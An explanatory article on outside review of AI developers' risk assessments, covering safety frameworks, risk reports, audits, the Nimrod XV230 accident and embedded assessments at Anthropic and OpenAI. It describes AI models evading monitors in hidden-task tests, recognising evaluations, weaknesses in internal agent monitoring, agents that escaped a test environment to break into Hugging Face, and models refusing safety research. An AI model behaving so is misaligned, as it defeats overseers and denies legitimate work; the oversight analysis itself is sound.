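# External scrutiny and challenge of AI risk assessments

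## What an AI risk assessment is and who checks it

An AI risk assessment is a documented judgement of what harm an AI system could do, how likely that harm is, and whether the safeguards are sufficient. Developers, the companies that build AI models, assess their most capable models for dangers such as help with biological weapons or a loss of human control. Public bodies assess the systems they use, for instance to decide who receives a benefit or a permit. In both cases, the organisation writing the assessment usually has a stake in the result, because an alarming assessment can delay a product or stop a programme, and outsiders rarely see all the evidence. External scrutiny means that people outside the organisation examine its assessment. A challenge is a reasoned objection that the organisation must answer or that readers can see.

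### The documents and their authors

The earliest document is usually the safety framework, a published policy in which a developer names dangerous levels of capability and sets out what it will do when a model reaches them. Anthropic, the San Francisco company that makes the Claude models, calls its framework the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). One of its thresholds is the ability to compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into a single year. A framework settles in advance which findings should lead to stronger safeguards or a delay, but does not assess any particular model. How firmly developers commit to these responses can vary. In version 3.0, of February 2026, Anthropic separated its own plans from its recommendations to the whole industry, and wrote that it could not commit to following the recommendations unilaterally.

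In a system card, published with a particular model, the developer's staff report how the model did on tests of capability and behaviour. The decision at stake is whether to release that model. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) describe the adoption of such documentation as uneven and add that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems.

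A risk report is periodic and covers the whole company. Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026), the first under version 3 of its framework, covers safeguards as well as models, includes models that only staff can use, and rates each of four catastrophic threats. Anthropic promises a new report every three to six months. It uses the ratings to justify continuing to develop and deploy its models at all, a larger decision than any single release.

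Under version 3.4 of the framework, Anthropic's own experts carry out the assessment and draft the report. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the framework, then decide whether the report is adequate and what it means for deployment. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that elects some of the directors, normally receive it after that approval. Version 3.0 assigned internal criticism to "separate internal reviewers", but version 3.4 has the company seek internal feedback without requiring separate reviewers. Outside review is required if the trust requests it, or if a report covers a model past the threshold for automated AI research and is so heavily redacted before publication that an outsider could not judge its conclusions. Anthropic determines whether a model has passed the threshold, and its officers, board or trust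 determine whether the redactions are that heavy. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary from an AI governance research centre, welcomes the risk reports for their transparency but notes that they "still largely rely on self-reporting".

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence at each step, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Engineers in nuclear power, offshore oil and other fields used safety cases long before AI developers did. They are useful to critics because the author must break the conclusion into smaller claims, which critics can challenge individually. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* for its model Claude Opus 4.6 is close to a safety case. Anthropic argued that its training methods rarely produce a model with dangerous goals of its own, that its assessment had found no such goals, and that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide them. It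 added that none of these claims would be enough alone. Anthropic (2026) had earlier required an "affirmative case" like this once a model crossed a certain research threshold. It judged that Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but wrote the report anyway because ruling out a crossing had come to depend on assessments that were more subjective than the company liked.

The categories overlap. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) includes a chapter on misalignment (models acting on goals that their developers did not intend) that is in effect a safety case, consisting largely of eight numbered claims, several with sub-claims.

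Public bodies write impact assessments for automated systems they want to use. An assessment describes what the system will decide, whom it will affect and what could go wrong, and it supports the decision to put the system into use. Canadian federal departments, for example, answer a standard questionnaire. The score places the system in one of four impact levels, and the level determines the precautions the department must take. Impact assessments concern the rights and livelihoods of identifiable groups of people, whereas risk reports concern catastrophe, but in both cases the organisation that wants the system in use writes the document.

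### Following one claim

In February 2026 Anthropic rated the catastrophic risk from one threat, AI that automates research and development, as "very low" for Claude Opus 4.6, then its most capable model. The section supporting this rating is only five pages long, so every step of the argument is easy to see.

The assessment begins with a threat model, an account of how the harm would come about. Rapid automated research could give one state or group a decisive technological lead. Models with dangerous goals could turn new technology against people. Automated AI research could also speed up AI itself and bring other risks sooner. Anthropic conceded that its staff had no consensus on how likely any of this was, and called it only a "best working guess" that this threat was the most likely to transform the world. It considered harm on this scale plausible once AI can automate nearly everything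 that people do to advance research in key fields, so it asked whether Opus 4.6 could fully automate that work. The rest of the argument depends on this choice of threshold, which a model that merely made human researchers much faster would not meet.

The key fields include robotics, energy and cyberwarfare, but Anthropic measured only AI research because it understands that field best. This is another judgement, and a fairly natural one. The company argues in its framework that AI research probably suits AI systems' current strengths, so warning signs should appear there early.

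The test results were less reassuring than the rating suggests. On the hard subset of SWE-bench Verified, a public set of software problems, Opus 4.6 solved an average of 21.24 out of 45. It scored at or near the maximum on most tasks in one internal research suite, so that suite can no longer be used to distinguish strong models from stronger ones. On a second internal suite, it scored 0.613. Anthropic's "rule-out threshold" for this suite was 0.6, a figure the suite's designer had chosen by judgement. A score below 0.6 would have let staff conclude that the model was not equivalent to an entry-level researcher. Once the model passed the threshold, Anthropic could no longer use the suite to rule out that equivalence and had to decide how much losing this evidence mattered.

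The assessment therefore relied heavily on a survey of 16 technical staff. Anthropic asked them whether there was a more than 50% chance that better tooling could turn the model into a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. None of them thought so. One gap they named was the model's inability to manage ambiguous, week-long tasks by itself. They also estimated that the model increased their productivity by between 30% and 700%, with a median of 100%. Anthropic chose the respondents, the wording and the 50% threshold, and decided which answers were relevant to the rating. The last piece of evidence was Anthropic's low-confidence estimate that the pace of improvement in its models had stayed roughly steady for a year.

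Anthropic based its conclusion on the model's limits, and judged these limits enough to justify leaving out a separate discussion of how people use the model. It also listed safeguards, including continued monitoring of research capabilities and continued checks for dangerous goals, but relied on them very little.

In standard risk management, as Ziosi and colleagues describe it, an organisation sets its criteria for an acceptable risk before it analyses anything. Anthropic had a criterion for capability, but it attached no probability to its verdict of "very low" risk, and elsewhere in the same section it called the risk simply "low".

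None of these choices is improper, and any assessor would have to make most of them. But a reader who thinks a large acceleration short of full automation is dangerous can accept all the test scores and still reject the conclusion.

### Four kinds of outside work

People use "evaluation" and "audit" loosely for almost any work an outsider does with a developer. The differences matter because each kind of work can give a favorable result when another would have found problems.

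Testing the model means running it on tasks and recording what it does. The UK AI Security Institute, a British government body, tests advanced models for dangerous capabilities and weak safeguards. Anthropic reported, for example, that earlier Claude models refused to take part in AI safety research especially often in the institute's testing. Apollo Research, an organisation founded in London, tests mainly for deception and for whether models covertly pursue unintended goals. Transluce, a nonprofit laboratory, builds tools for examining how AI systems behave and why. Testers supply facts about a model and need not judge whether the developer drew the right conclusion from its own evidence.

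A reviewer of the argument instead checks whether the evidence in the developer's document supports its conclusion. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that measures what AI models can do, has reviewed several of Anthropic's reports. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, METR is funded by donations and accepts no payment for this work, although developers give it free access to their models. METR (2026) agreed with the "very low" claim about Opus 4.6 but found the evidence in the report inadequate to establish it. Such a review can need little access. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), for example, was based solely on the company's internal version of the August report.

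An audit checks claims or conduct against a stated standard and ends in an opinion. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) calls for auditors with deep access to non-public information to verify AI developers' safety and security claims and evaluate their systems and practices against relevant standards. Developers' commitments can be much narrower. In version 3.0 of its framework, Anthropic committed to an outside review, about once a year, of whether it had kept its main procedural commitments. It limited that review to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes", so a developer could pass such a review and still have a dangerous model. The review might find, for example, that a round of evaluations was finished three days late, as Anthropic reported about itself in 2024.

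In an independent assessment from scratch, assessors work out their own answer without relying on the developer's. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR's staff studied internal data over about 11 weeks and interviewed employees. According to Scripps News, they estimated that Anthropic's models were getting better at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. This kind of assessment is the most expensive and depends most on what the developer is willing to show. Embedded assessments, in which outsiders work inside the company, are an attempt to address that dependence. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced the start of one with METR.

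One organisation can do several kinds of work at once. METR published its independent assessment and a review of the matching section in Anthropic's August report on the same day, and based both on the same access. Several organisations in this field belong to the AI Evaluator Forum, an association that develops common standards for outside assessments.

### What makes an assessment meaningful

An assessment is informative if it would have read differently if the risk had been high. Length and technical detail do not guarantee this. If a developer would publish a rating of "very low" whatever the actual risk, readers learn nothing about the risk from that rating, even when it is correct.

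Probability theory gives the idea a measure, the ratio

$$L = \frac{P(\text{"very low"} \mid \text{risk is high})}{P(\text{"very low"} \mid \text{risk is low})}$$

A reader multiplies the prior odds that the risk is high by *L* to get the odds after reading the report. Suppose the reader starts with a 10% chance that the risk is high, and the developer would report "very low" 95% of the time if the risk were low. If the developer would also report "very low" 80% of the time when the risk is high, reading that report lowers the reader's estimate only to about 8.6%. If the developer would do so 10% of the time, the estimate falls to about 1.2%. These numbers are invented, and real ones would be very hard to get, but they show how much the reader's estimate depends on what the developer would have written if the risk were high.

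The same question applies to a single test. SHADE-Arena tests whether a model can complete a hidden side task without being noticed, and Opus 4.6 succeeded 18% of the time when its reasoning was available and monitored. Anthropic did not call this strong evidence, but it noted that the test "could realistically have revealed concerning capabilities" and had not, which makes the result weak but informative. Another test measured whether the model could misbehave so rarely that testers would miss it. Anthropic found that it had failed to draw out the model's real ability and put no confidence in the result. The model could have scored poorly on that test whether or not it was dangerous.

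The February claim about automated research does only moderately well by this standard. Some of the 16 staff could have answered yes, and readers would have seen it. But the model passed the 0.6 threshold and the rating was still "very low". Anthropic explains that matching an entry-level researcher on well-scoped tasks is still far from automating all of the company's research. That is reasonable, but it means that a model could pass this threshold without changing the conclusion. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that the company had raised its estimate of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low" in August, citing recent cybersecurity incidents. The August rating for automated research was also "low"; METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepts that rating but considers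 it plausible that the models had already crossed an early-warning threshold. The changes are some evidence that Anthropic adjusts its ratings to the facts, but they don't show how bad the facts would have to be before it published a rating of "high".

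## Why a developer's own assessment is not enough

A company that rates its own model is "checking its own homework", to adapt a phrase from Brundage and colleagues, who add that the practice has a poor record in other industries. This objection combines three concerns that are better treated separately because they call for different remedies. The developer may want a reassuring answer. Its staff may honestly fail to look for a worrying one. Even if neither problem is present, readers cannot confirm its absence.

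A well-documented aircraft accident provides a test of all three. On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force reconnaissance plane, Nimrod XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Fuel had met a hot-air pipe low in the fuselage, probably after overflowing during air-to-air refuelling. Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister, led an independent inquiry into the wider causes and reported in *The Nimrod Review* (2009).

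BAE Systems, the Nimrod's manufacturer, wrote most of the aircraft's safety case between 2001 and 2004, and a project team at the Ministry of Defence finished it in 2005. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, acted as independent adviser. In the inquiry's executive summary, reproduced in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, Haddon-Cave called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish" and concluded that a competent one would have identified the fire risk and prevented the accident.

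### Conflict of interest

A developer benefits from a "low" risk rating and makes many of the choices that lead to it, as Anthropic did with its staff survey on Claude Opus 4.6. A developer can favour the convenient answer at each step without writing anything false.

In its safety assessment of the Nimrod aircraft, BAE left 40% of the hazards "open" and 30% "unclassified". According to a summary reproduced by Parallel Project Training, BAE's representatives gave the customer the impression at handover meetings in 2004 that the task was complete, and deliberately did not disclose how much was unfinished. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *BAE Systems, QinetiQ Blamed in U.K. for Nimrod Crash* records BAE's reply that the cause of the accident "will never finally be determined".

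Selbst (2021), in *An Institutional View Of Algorithmic Impact Assessments*, expects a milder version of this from technology firms. Only the people who build a system have the knowledge to assess it, so any rule requiring an assessment leaves them considerable discretion. He argues that the profit motive and the wish to avoid liability will influence how they use that discretion.

This argument shows only that developers have a motive to understate risk. That motive gives no reason to doubt a developer that reports a high risk. Developers also have reasons to be accurate, since a catastrophe would hurt them and a dishonest report may drive away the staff they most need. Outside reviewers will not necessarily do better, because a reviewer paid by the developer can have the same motive. Economists found this problem among pollution auditors in an experiment in India.

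### Confirmation bias

Confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes, affects even honest people. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) cites this bias and conflicted incentives as reasons for outsiders to review the safety cases that developers write.

Everyone involved with the Nimrod assumed that it was "safe anyway" because the fleet had flown for 30 years. The Military Aviation Authority's *Manual of Air System Safety Cases (MASSC)*, guidance from the British military air safety regulator, lists the resulting errors in the safety case. The safety case recorded a fire detection and suppression system in the compartment where the fire broke out, which had neither. It described the hot-air pipe as in use only during engine start, but crews routinely used it throughout the flight. It estimated one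 fuel coupling leak per million flying hours, although the fleet had about 30 such leaks a year in 1988. Checking the aircraft or its maintenance records would have exposed any of these errors.

In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, a speech to nuclear engineers, Haddon-Cave (2017) blamed the form of the safety case as well as the people who wrote it. People who set out to argue that a system is safe, rather than ask what might make it unsafe, tend to find evidence that it is safe. For this reason, he wanted to rename it a "risk case". An AI developer whose earlier models have caused no catastrophe is in a similar position to the Nimrod's engineers, but has a much shorter record to rely on.

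But the remedy for confirmation bias is someone who starts from a different assumption and has the job of attacking the argument. That person could work for the developer, and outsiders may share the assumption, as they did on the Nimrod aircraft. That single case doesn't show how common the problem is among AI companies.

### Evidence that readers cannot check

Even if a developer is honest and its staff are free of bias, readers have only its word for this. Brundage and colleagues point out that published information rarely gives the precise conditions of a test or lets outsiders judge whether the developer softened or withheld bad results. Publishing everything would not easily solve this, because some details are legitimately confidential and many need an expert to interpret them.

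The Nimrod's safety case could be read in full only at a single computer terminal at a BAE site, and few of the people who flew and maintained the aircraft knew it existed. The Military Aviation Authority believes these crews would have caught the mistake about the hot-air pipe, so the secrecy harmed safety as well as public trust.

This is the most robust of the three arguments because it does not depend on the developer being at fault. It also underlies the "trust but verify" approach. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) recommends that approach, drawing on the history of consumer products and energy to argue for independent checks of companies' safety claims. The argument does not, however, apply to decisions inside the company, where staff can see the evidence. Readers of an external review must also trust the reviewer, who may have seen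 too little or be unable to speak freely.

### How much a reviewer can change

The numbers in this example are invented. A reader thinks there is a 20% chance that the risk from a new model is unacceptable. The developer reports "low" risk for 98% of safe models and 70% of unsafe ones. The arithmetic is the same whether the 70% comes from dishonesty, bias or weak tests.

Out of 10,000 such models, 2,000 are unsafe and 8,000 are safe. The developer reports "low" for 1,400 of the unsafe models and 7,840 of the safe ones, so after a "low" report

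$$P(\text{unsafe} \mid \text{"low"}) = \frac{0.20 \times 0.70}{0.20 \times 0.70 + 0.80 \times 0.98} = \frac{1{,}400}{9{,}240} \approx 15\%$$

The report has changed the reader's estimate by about five percentage points, but bad news from the same developer would have changed it much more. The developer reports something worse than "low" for 600 unsafe models and only 160 safe ones, so such a report would raise the estimated probability that the model is unsafe to 79%. A self-assessment can therefore be very informative when it goes against the developer's interest.

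Now suppose a reviewer examines every model rated "low" and publicly objects to 60% of the unsafe ones and 10% of the safe ones. The table gives the reader's new estimate for this review and for two weaker ones. With poor access, the reviewer objects to only 20% of the unsafe models but still to 10% of the safe ones. With suppression, the reviewer has good access, but half of all objections never become public.

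| What the reader sees after a "low" report | Unsafe models | Safe models | Chance that the risk is unacceptable |
|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 1,400 | 7,840 | 1,400 / 9,240 ≈ 15% |
| Good review, no objection | 1,400 × 0.40 = 560 | 7,840 × 0.90 = 7,056 | 560 / 7,616 ≈ 7% |
| Good review, objection | 1,400 × 0.60 = 840 | 7,840 × 0.10 = 784 | 840 / 1,624 ≈ 52% |
| Poor access, no objection | 1,400 × 0.80 = 1,120 | 7,840 × 0.90 = 7,056 | 1,120 / 8,176 ≈ 14% |
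| Half of objections suppressed, none seen | 1,400 × 0.70 = 980 | 7,840 × 0.95 = 7,448 | 980 / 8,428 ≈ 12% |

The estimated probability that a model is unsafe halves if a good reviewer raises no objection and more than triples if the reviewer objects. Nearly half of objections still concern safe models, because safe models are much more common, so the developer deserves a chance to answer.

When a reviewer has poor access, readers can learn almost nothing from the reviewer's silence. When objections are suppressed, the ones that still reach readers are as informative as before (420 unsafe models against 392 safe ones, again 52% unsafe), but readers see half as many, and the reviewer is now sometimes silent because an objection was suppressed.

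The worse problem is that a reader may not know which kind of review took place. If a reviewer with poor access raises no concerns, a reader who mistakes this for the result of a good review will estimate 7% when the right figure is 14%. This mistake is easy to make. Brundage and colleagues report that developers usually grant access through one-off contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and that they can substantially influence the scope and publication of the work.

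The opacity also hurts careful developers. A "low" risk rating deserves much more weight if the developer would have admitted a high risk, but a reader who can't tell that developer from a careless one has to discount both developers' ratings.

### The case for internal assessment

An assessment has some benefits even if nobody outside the developer reads it. An engineer who has to list the ways a model could cause harm may find one and fix it. The Military Aviation Authority quotes Lord Cullen, the judge who investigated the 1988 explosion on the Piper Alpha oil platform, as describing safety cases as the means by which an operator "demonstrates to itself the safety of its activities". Internal work can also start while the design is still easy to change, and staff may record their doubts more frankly if they don't expect a competitor or a litigant to read them.

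There is also evidence against having outsiders write safety cases. According to Haddon-Cave, a railway inspector told Cullen's later inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash that safety cases written by outside consultants were "completely ineffective". Senior executives told the inquiry that they had been surprised by how valuable their employees' input was. Haddon-Cave recommended that the armed forces bring their safety cases in-house and give maintainers and operators a major role in writing them.

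This is a good argument about who should write an assessment, but it has much less bearing on who should check it. Haddon-Cave objected to documents that manufacturers and consultants wrote on behalf of the people who flew the aircraft. An AI developer usually both builds and runs the model, so its assessment is already in-house. Haddon-Cave also wanted an independent regulator. In his December 2009 statement, *Nimrod Review*, he welcomed the ministry's acceptance of 80 of his 84 recommendations, including a new independent airworthiness authority (Haddon-Cave, 2009). Cullen thought that a safety case should be part of a continuing dialogue with a regulator.

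Selbst offers more direct support, with qualifications. He says impact assessments should make firms consider social harms early and reduce them, and should leave a record of decisions and tests from which policymakers can learn. He doubts that firms will fully achieve the first goal in the short term, for the reasons of profit and liability already mentioned. But he argues that the record is useful even if compliance is incomplete, and that keeping it may gradually make the industry more accountable. This is a reason to require assessments even from firms that will do them imperfectly, but it gives less support for keeping them secret, because policymakers can't learn from a record they never see.

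### False comfort

A more serious objection to outside review is that it can make people feel safer without making them safer. The Nimrod is an obvious example because its independent adviser, QinetiQ, signed off the work, but how well it supports the objection depends heavily on what QinetiQ did.

QinetiQ did not audit the Nimrod safety case. The ministry's project team should have appointed an Independent Safety Advisor to do that, but never properly did so. QinetiQ had the looser role of "independent advisor" and, according to the summary that Parallel Project Training reproduces, never clarified what this involved. It sent someone inadequately briefed to the critical handover meeting and signed off BAE's work without having read any of BAE's reports. The Independent's *10 named and shamed over Nimrod crash* notes that Haddon-Cave criticised QinetiQ's task manager for failing to give any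 real independent assurance. QinetiQ said it would seek to learn from the report.

Nobody carried out a careful review, so the case is poor evidence that one would have failed. Someone who read the reports would have had a good chance of noticing that 40% of the hazards were still open. The case is much better evidence that people can mistake a reviewer's name for a review. An adviser who reads nothing is just as likely to approve an unsafe aircraft as a safe one, so with the numbers from the worked example, the approval should have left a 15% estimate unchanged. Anyone who mistook it for a competent reviewer's verdict would have lowered the estimate to 7%.

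It is hard to say whether the sign-off made things worse than having no adviser. The project team didn't read BAE's reports carefully either, and might have accepted them even without the sign-off. But the team probably had less reason to read them once it believed that someone else had.

Diligent reviewers can also give false reassurance if they examine the wrong thing. Haddon-Cave found that audits of safety cases tended to examine process rather than substance, and a witness at the Ladbroke Grove inquiry complained of auditors who "chase paper trails" and seldom ask whether the safety case is adequate. Anthropic's yearly review of procedural compliance is similarly narrow, but should mislead only readers who overlook its stated limit.

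### Necessary for what?

Outside scrutiny is useful for a developer's own decisions but not strictly necessary, because the developer's staff can see the evidence and the company can appoint internal critics with the authority to delay a release. Outsiders are most useful when everyone inside the company shares an assumption, which is also when the company is least likely to notice that it needs them.

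Outside scrutiny is necessary to reassure the public, customers or a government whenever the evidence is private and the developer benefits from the rating. The exceptions are bad news from the developer, which readers can take seriously without a reviewer, and some claims about publicly available models, which outsiders can test themselves. Neither exception helps much with a "low" risk rating for a model that only the developer's staff can use.

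Scrutiny is not sufficient for either purpose. Brundage and colleagues write that auditors could rule out material deception by the company only at the highest of four audit levels, which is not yet feasible. Even a reviewer who sees everything can only report problems, and someone else has to fix them. BAE had listed the Nimrod's fire hazard as H73 but left it open. The ministry's project team later classified it as "Tolerable", and the aircraft kept flying.

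## What reviewers need to see

How much access a reviewer needs depends on the claim. Anyone with the published report can check whether a developer's test scores support its conclusion. A reviewer probably has to spend time inside the company to find out whether staff act on warnings from their monitoring system.

### Public documents and ordinary queries

A reviewer who has only public documents can examine the reasoning, for example by questioning the threshold in Anthropic's February claim about automated research. But the reviewer has to trust that the test scores are accurate, that Anthropic reported all the relevant tests, and that the employees it surveyed answered candidly. According to Brundage and colleagues, most outside assessments still rely on public information and on products that anyone can use.

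A reviewer who can query the model can replace some of this trust with measurements. Developers often allow this before a release. OpenAI has supported outside tests of early versions of its models since GPT-4. For GPT-5, it coordinated tests in areas including long autonomous tasks, deception, laboratory planning and offensive hacking. A tester with this access can repeat a benchmark and expose an inflated score, or find a dangerous ability that the developer missed.

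A tester who finds nothing dangerous learns less than one who finds something. The ordinary version of a model refuses many dangerous requests, and a refusal doesn't show whether the model could have complied. A tester given an early version also has to assume that it behaves like the version the developer releases. And the model may recognise the test. Apollo Research warns that a model that can deceive and can tell when it is being evaluated could appear harmless during the evaluation and behave differently once in use.

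### Models without safeguards and raw reasoning text

Some developers give testers a version of the model that does not refuse requests. A developer may claim that its model cannot help anyone build a biological weapon, or that it could help but safeguards prevent this. Testers need the unrestricted version to check the claim about ability, and the ordinary version to check the claim about safeguards. They cannot learn from either version how the developer's own staff use the model or what they let it do.

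Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, but customers often see only a summary. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute tested whether four models would sabotage safety research in a simulated AI laboratory, and whether the models could tell a test from real use. They had the full reasoning text of the three Claude models but not of GPT-5. When a Claude model behaved well, they could check its reasoning for signs that it had recognised the test. Without the full text, equally good behaviour from GPT-5 would have been harder to interpret.

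A model may also recognise a test without writing anything about it. Apollo Research therefore wants evaluators to have "white-box" access, meaning the ability to inspect and alter the model's internal computations. Evaluators could then try to weaken whatever inside the model represents being in a test, and see whether its behaviour gets worse.

Reviewers can get access to models that the public never sees. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), each participating developer shared its most capable internal model, along with raw reasoning text, so METR could measure those models itself. The developers also described how their staff used and monitored AI, but for this METR depended much more on what they chose to provide.

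### Internal documents and staff interviews

Internal documents let a reviewer compare the developer's public account with its own records. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* drew on five passages that Anthropic had redacted from the public version, a draft of the company's internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. In the February case, a reviewer with the survey form and the full responses could check whether its wording had influenced the 16 employees' answers, and whether some of the 16 "no" answers had been close to a "yes".

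When METR reviewed an earlier pilot risk report from Anthropic, it received existing internal documents, written answers to its questions, and spoken answers in interviews with key employees. Ordinary internal documents are better evidence than the answers, because staff write them for colleagues who need them to be right, but answer a reviewer knowing that the reviewer may publish a judgement of what they say. Even with internal documents, the reviewer usually has to trust the developer's selection, because the reviewer can't ask for a file without knowing that it exists.

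Interviews help reviewers find what a report leaves out. An employee can mention a failed test or an unreported argument, and the reviewer can then ask for the records. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that employees "help you find your blind spots" (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, Boise State Public Radio, 2026).

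An interview's value depends on who chooses the employee and who else is listening. An employee management picks may be knowledgeable and honest, but is less likely to have a complaint. METR proposed in October 2026 that developers allow private interviews, as CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reported.

### Work inside the company

Some claims are more about the company than the model. A developer may argue that a model with dangerous goals could do little harm because staff monitor everything it does. To check this, a reviewer needs to know whether the monitoring covers the model's important actions and catches harmful ones, and whether anyone responds to alerts. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) argue in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, a GovAI paper, that it is hard for outsiders to examine these things, or to do so securely,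 from material the company can send them.

They recommend embedded assessments, usually on site, with "employee-like" access to the developer's systems, staff and documents. This means access comparable to that of employees who do similar risk assessments, or of senior alignment researchers. They would also reverse the usual burden of justification, so that evaluators get any further information they request unless the developer gives them a specific reason for refusing. At a minimum, they want these assessments to cover the monitoring of AI agents (models that carry out tasks by themselves) inside the company, the security controls and permissions that restrict those agents, and the alignment of the models.

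Working on site also makes it easier to protect the material. The developer can supervise visitors and limit what they take away, which is harder if evaluators keep copies on their own computers. Those computers could also be attacked. METR reported two security incidents in 2026, in which attackers stole a key for using public models and later probed its publicly accessible systems, although METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. However, evaluators on site are more likely to come across secrets unrelated to their work, and the developer's employees have to spend time helping them.

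Even with an employee's access, a reviewer has to choose what to read. Suppose that a model does something dangerous in one of every 10,000 recorded sessions (an invented rate), and that the reviewer reads a random 3,000 of them. The chance of seeing no dangerous session at all is

$$\left(1 - \frac{1}{10{,}000}\right)^{3{,}000} \approx 74\%$$

The reviewer would have to read about 30,000 sessions to bring this chance down to 5%. A small team can't do that in a few weeks, so it has to leave much of the reading to AI systems, which also make mistakes. If those systems notice only half of the dangerous sessions they read, the number needed doubles to about 60,000. The calculation also assumes that the reviewer draws the sample. If the developer picks the sessions, reading more of them may not help.

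### Assurance levels and minimum conditions

Brundage and colleagues propose grading audits by the confidence they justify, on a scale of four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on information from the company and can mainly describe the properties of a particular system. At the higher levels, they make fewer assumptions and examine the full range of the company's systems, processes and risks.

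| Level | What distinguishes it | Recommendation or status |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | The best of current practice in AI | A baseline for advanced AI generally |
| AAL-2 | More non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements, a broader view of risks across the company | A near-term goal for the leading developers |
| AAL-3 | Fewer assumptions taken for granted than at AAL-2 | Not yet feasible |
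| AAL-4 | Auditors can rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

The levels of access do not correspond exactly to the levels on this scale. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to have access in proportion to the assurance the audit is meant to give, including where necessary the model's internals, training processes, records of how the company allocates computing power, governance records and staff interviews. But an auditor who used all this access to study a single model would still lack the broad view of the company that AAL-2 requires.

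The AI Evaluator Forum's standard AEF-1 sets minimum operating conditions for outside evaluators, who can also use it to describe the conditions of a particular review. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that Transluce will use AEF-1 to document the conditions of its work in its final report. This lets readers tell whether a review had good access, though it doesn't widen that access. A minimum standard also can't guarantee enough access to assess every claim, since a reviewer of training needs different records from a reviewer of biological risks.

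Charnock and colleagues add that the forum has endorsed embedded assessments and outlined minimum conditions for their credibility.

### The first embedded exercises

METR carried out the first embedded assessment of a leading AI developer in March 2026. A METR staff member spent three weeks testing part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents. The tests exposed several previously unknown vulnerabilities, some of which Anthropic has since fixed. METR (2026) judged that none of the vulnerabilities severely undermined the main claims in the *Sabotage Risk Report* for Claude Opus 4.6.

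That report relied partly on Anthropic's ability to notice misbehaviour. A reviewer with only the document could have criticised its description of the monitoring but could hardly have found these weaknesses. Still, one person looked at one part of the system for three weeks, so METR's reassuring judgement covers only what that person had time to find. The resulting 26-page report went to Anthropic. Few of the researcher's colleagues could check the details, because only some METR staff received the report, and their version was redacted.

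A similar exercise took place at OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August, when METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, each sent one researcher to examine the company's internal monitoring. The researchers could see internal code and documentation and talk to some technical staff, but OpenAI had them accompanied on site, and they worked on its devices, which never left the premises. They found several new vulnerabilities, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*.

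The researchers' findings applied to the system as it stood on or before 21 July, and OpenAI was already expanding the system during the exercise. OpenAI later told them that it had fixed every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards. The researchers had not verified this, so readers have independent evidence of the vulnerabilities but not of the fixes.

The two organisations also investigated an actual incident at OpenAI that summer. In July, OpenAI's agents had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. Two METR employees and one Redwood researcher initially had two days on site. OpenAI invited them back twice, for a total of six days, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

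Charnock and colleagues note that the investigators could neither query the model involved nor directly access the relevant infrastructure data. They could study the records of what the agents had done and written. Access of this kind is better suited to establishing what happened than why, because investigators can't test a suspected motive by placing the model in a slightly different situation and seeing whether its behaviour changes.

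The amount of material was also a problem. The investigators left much of the analysis to AI agents, which they acknowledged had "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three, later wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or hard to understand, or lacked important details. More days on site would have helped with this but would not have made up for the missing model.

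### What Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed his company to hosting embedded evaluators on a continuing basis. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, then promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR on 15 October. On 16 November OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* introduced pilots with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of AI models.

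The table compares Anthropic's arrangement with the two OpenAI pilots whose terms are most detailed.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | Continuing, by Amodei's commitment; six people | Four months; six people | Six weeks from early December |
| Models | Roughly what Anthropic's risk assessment teams can use; no access to model architecture | Selected public and unreleased models, including versions saved during training | A handful, at least one of them internal, with raw reasoning text |
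| Documents and data | Roughly what those teams can see; no customer data or legally privileged information | Relevant code, training data and records, within agreed questions, models and periods | Selected alignment tests, many transcripts, safety case documents |
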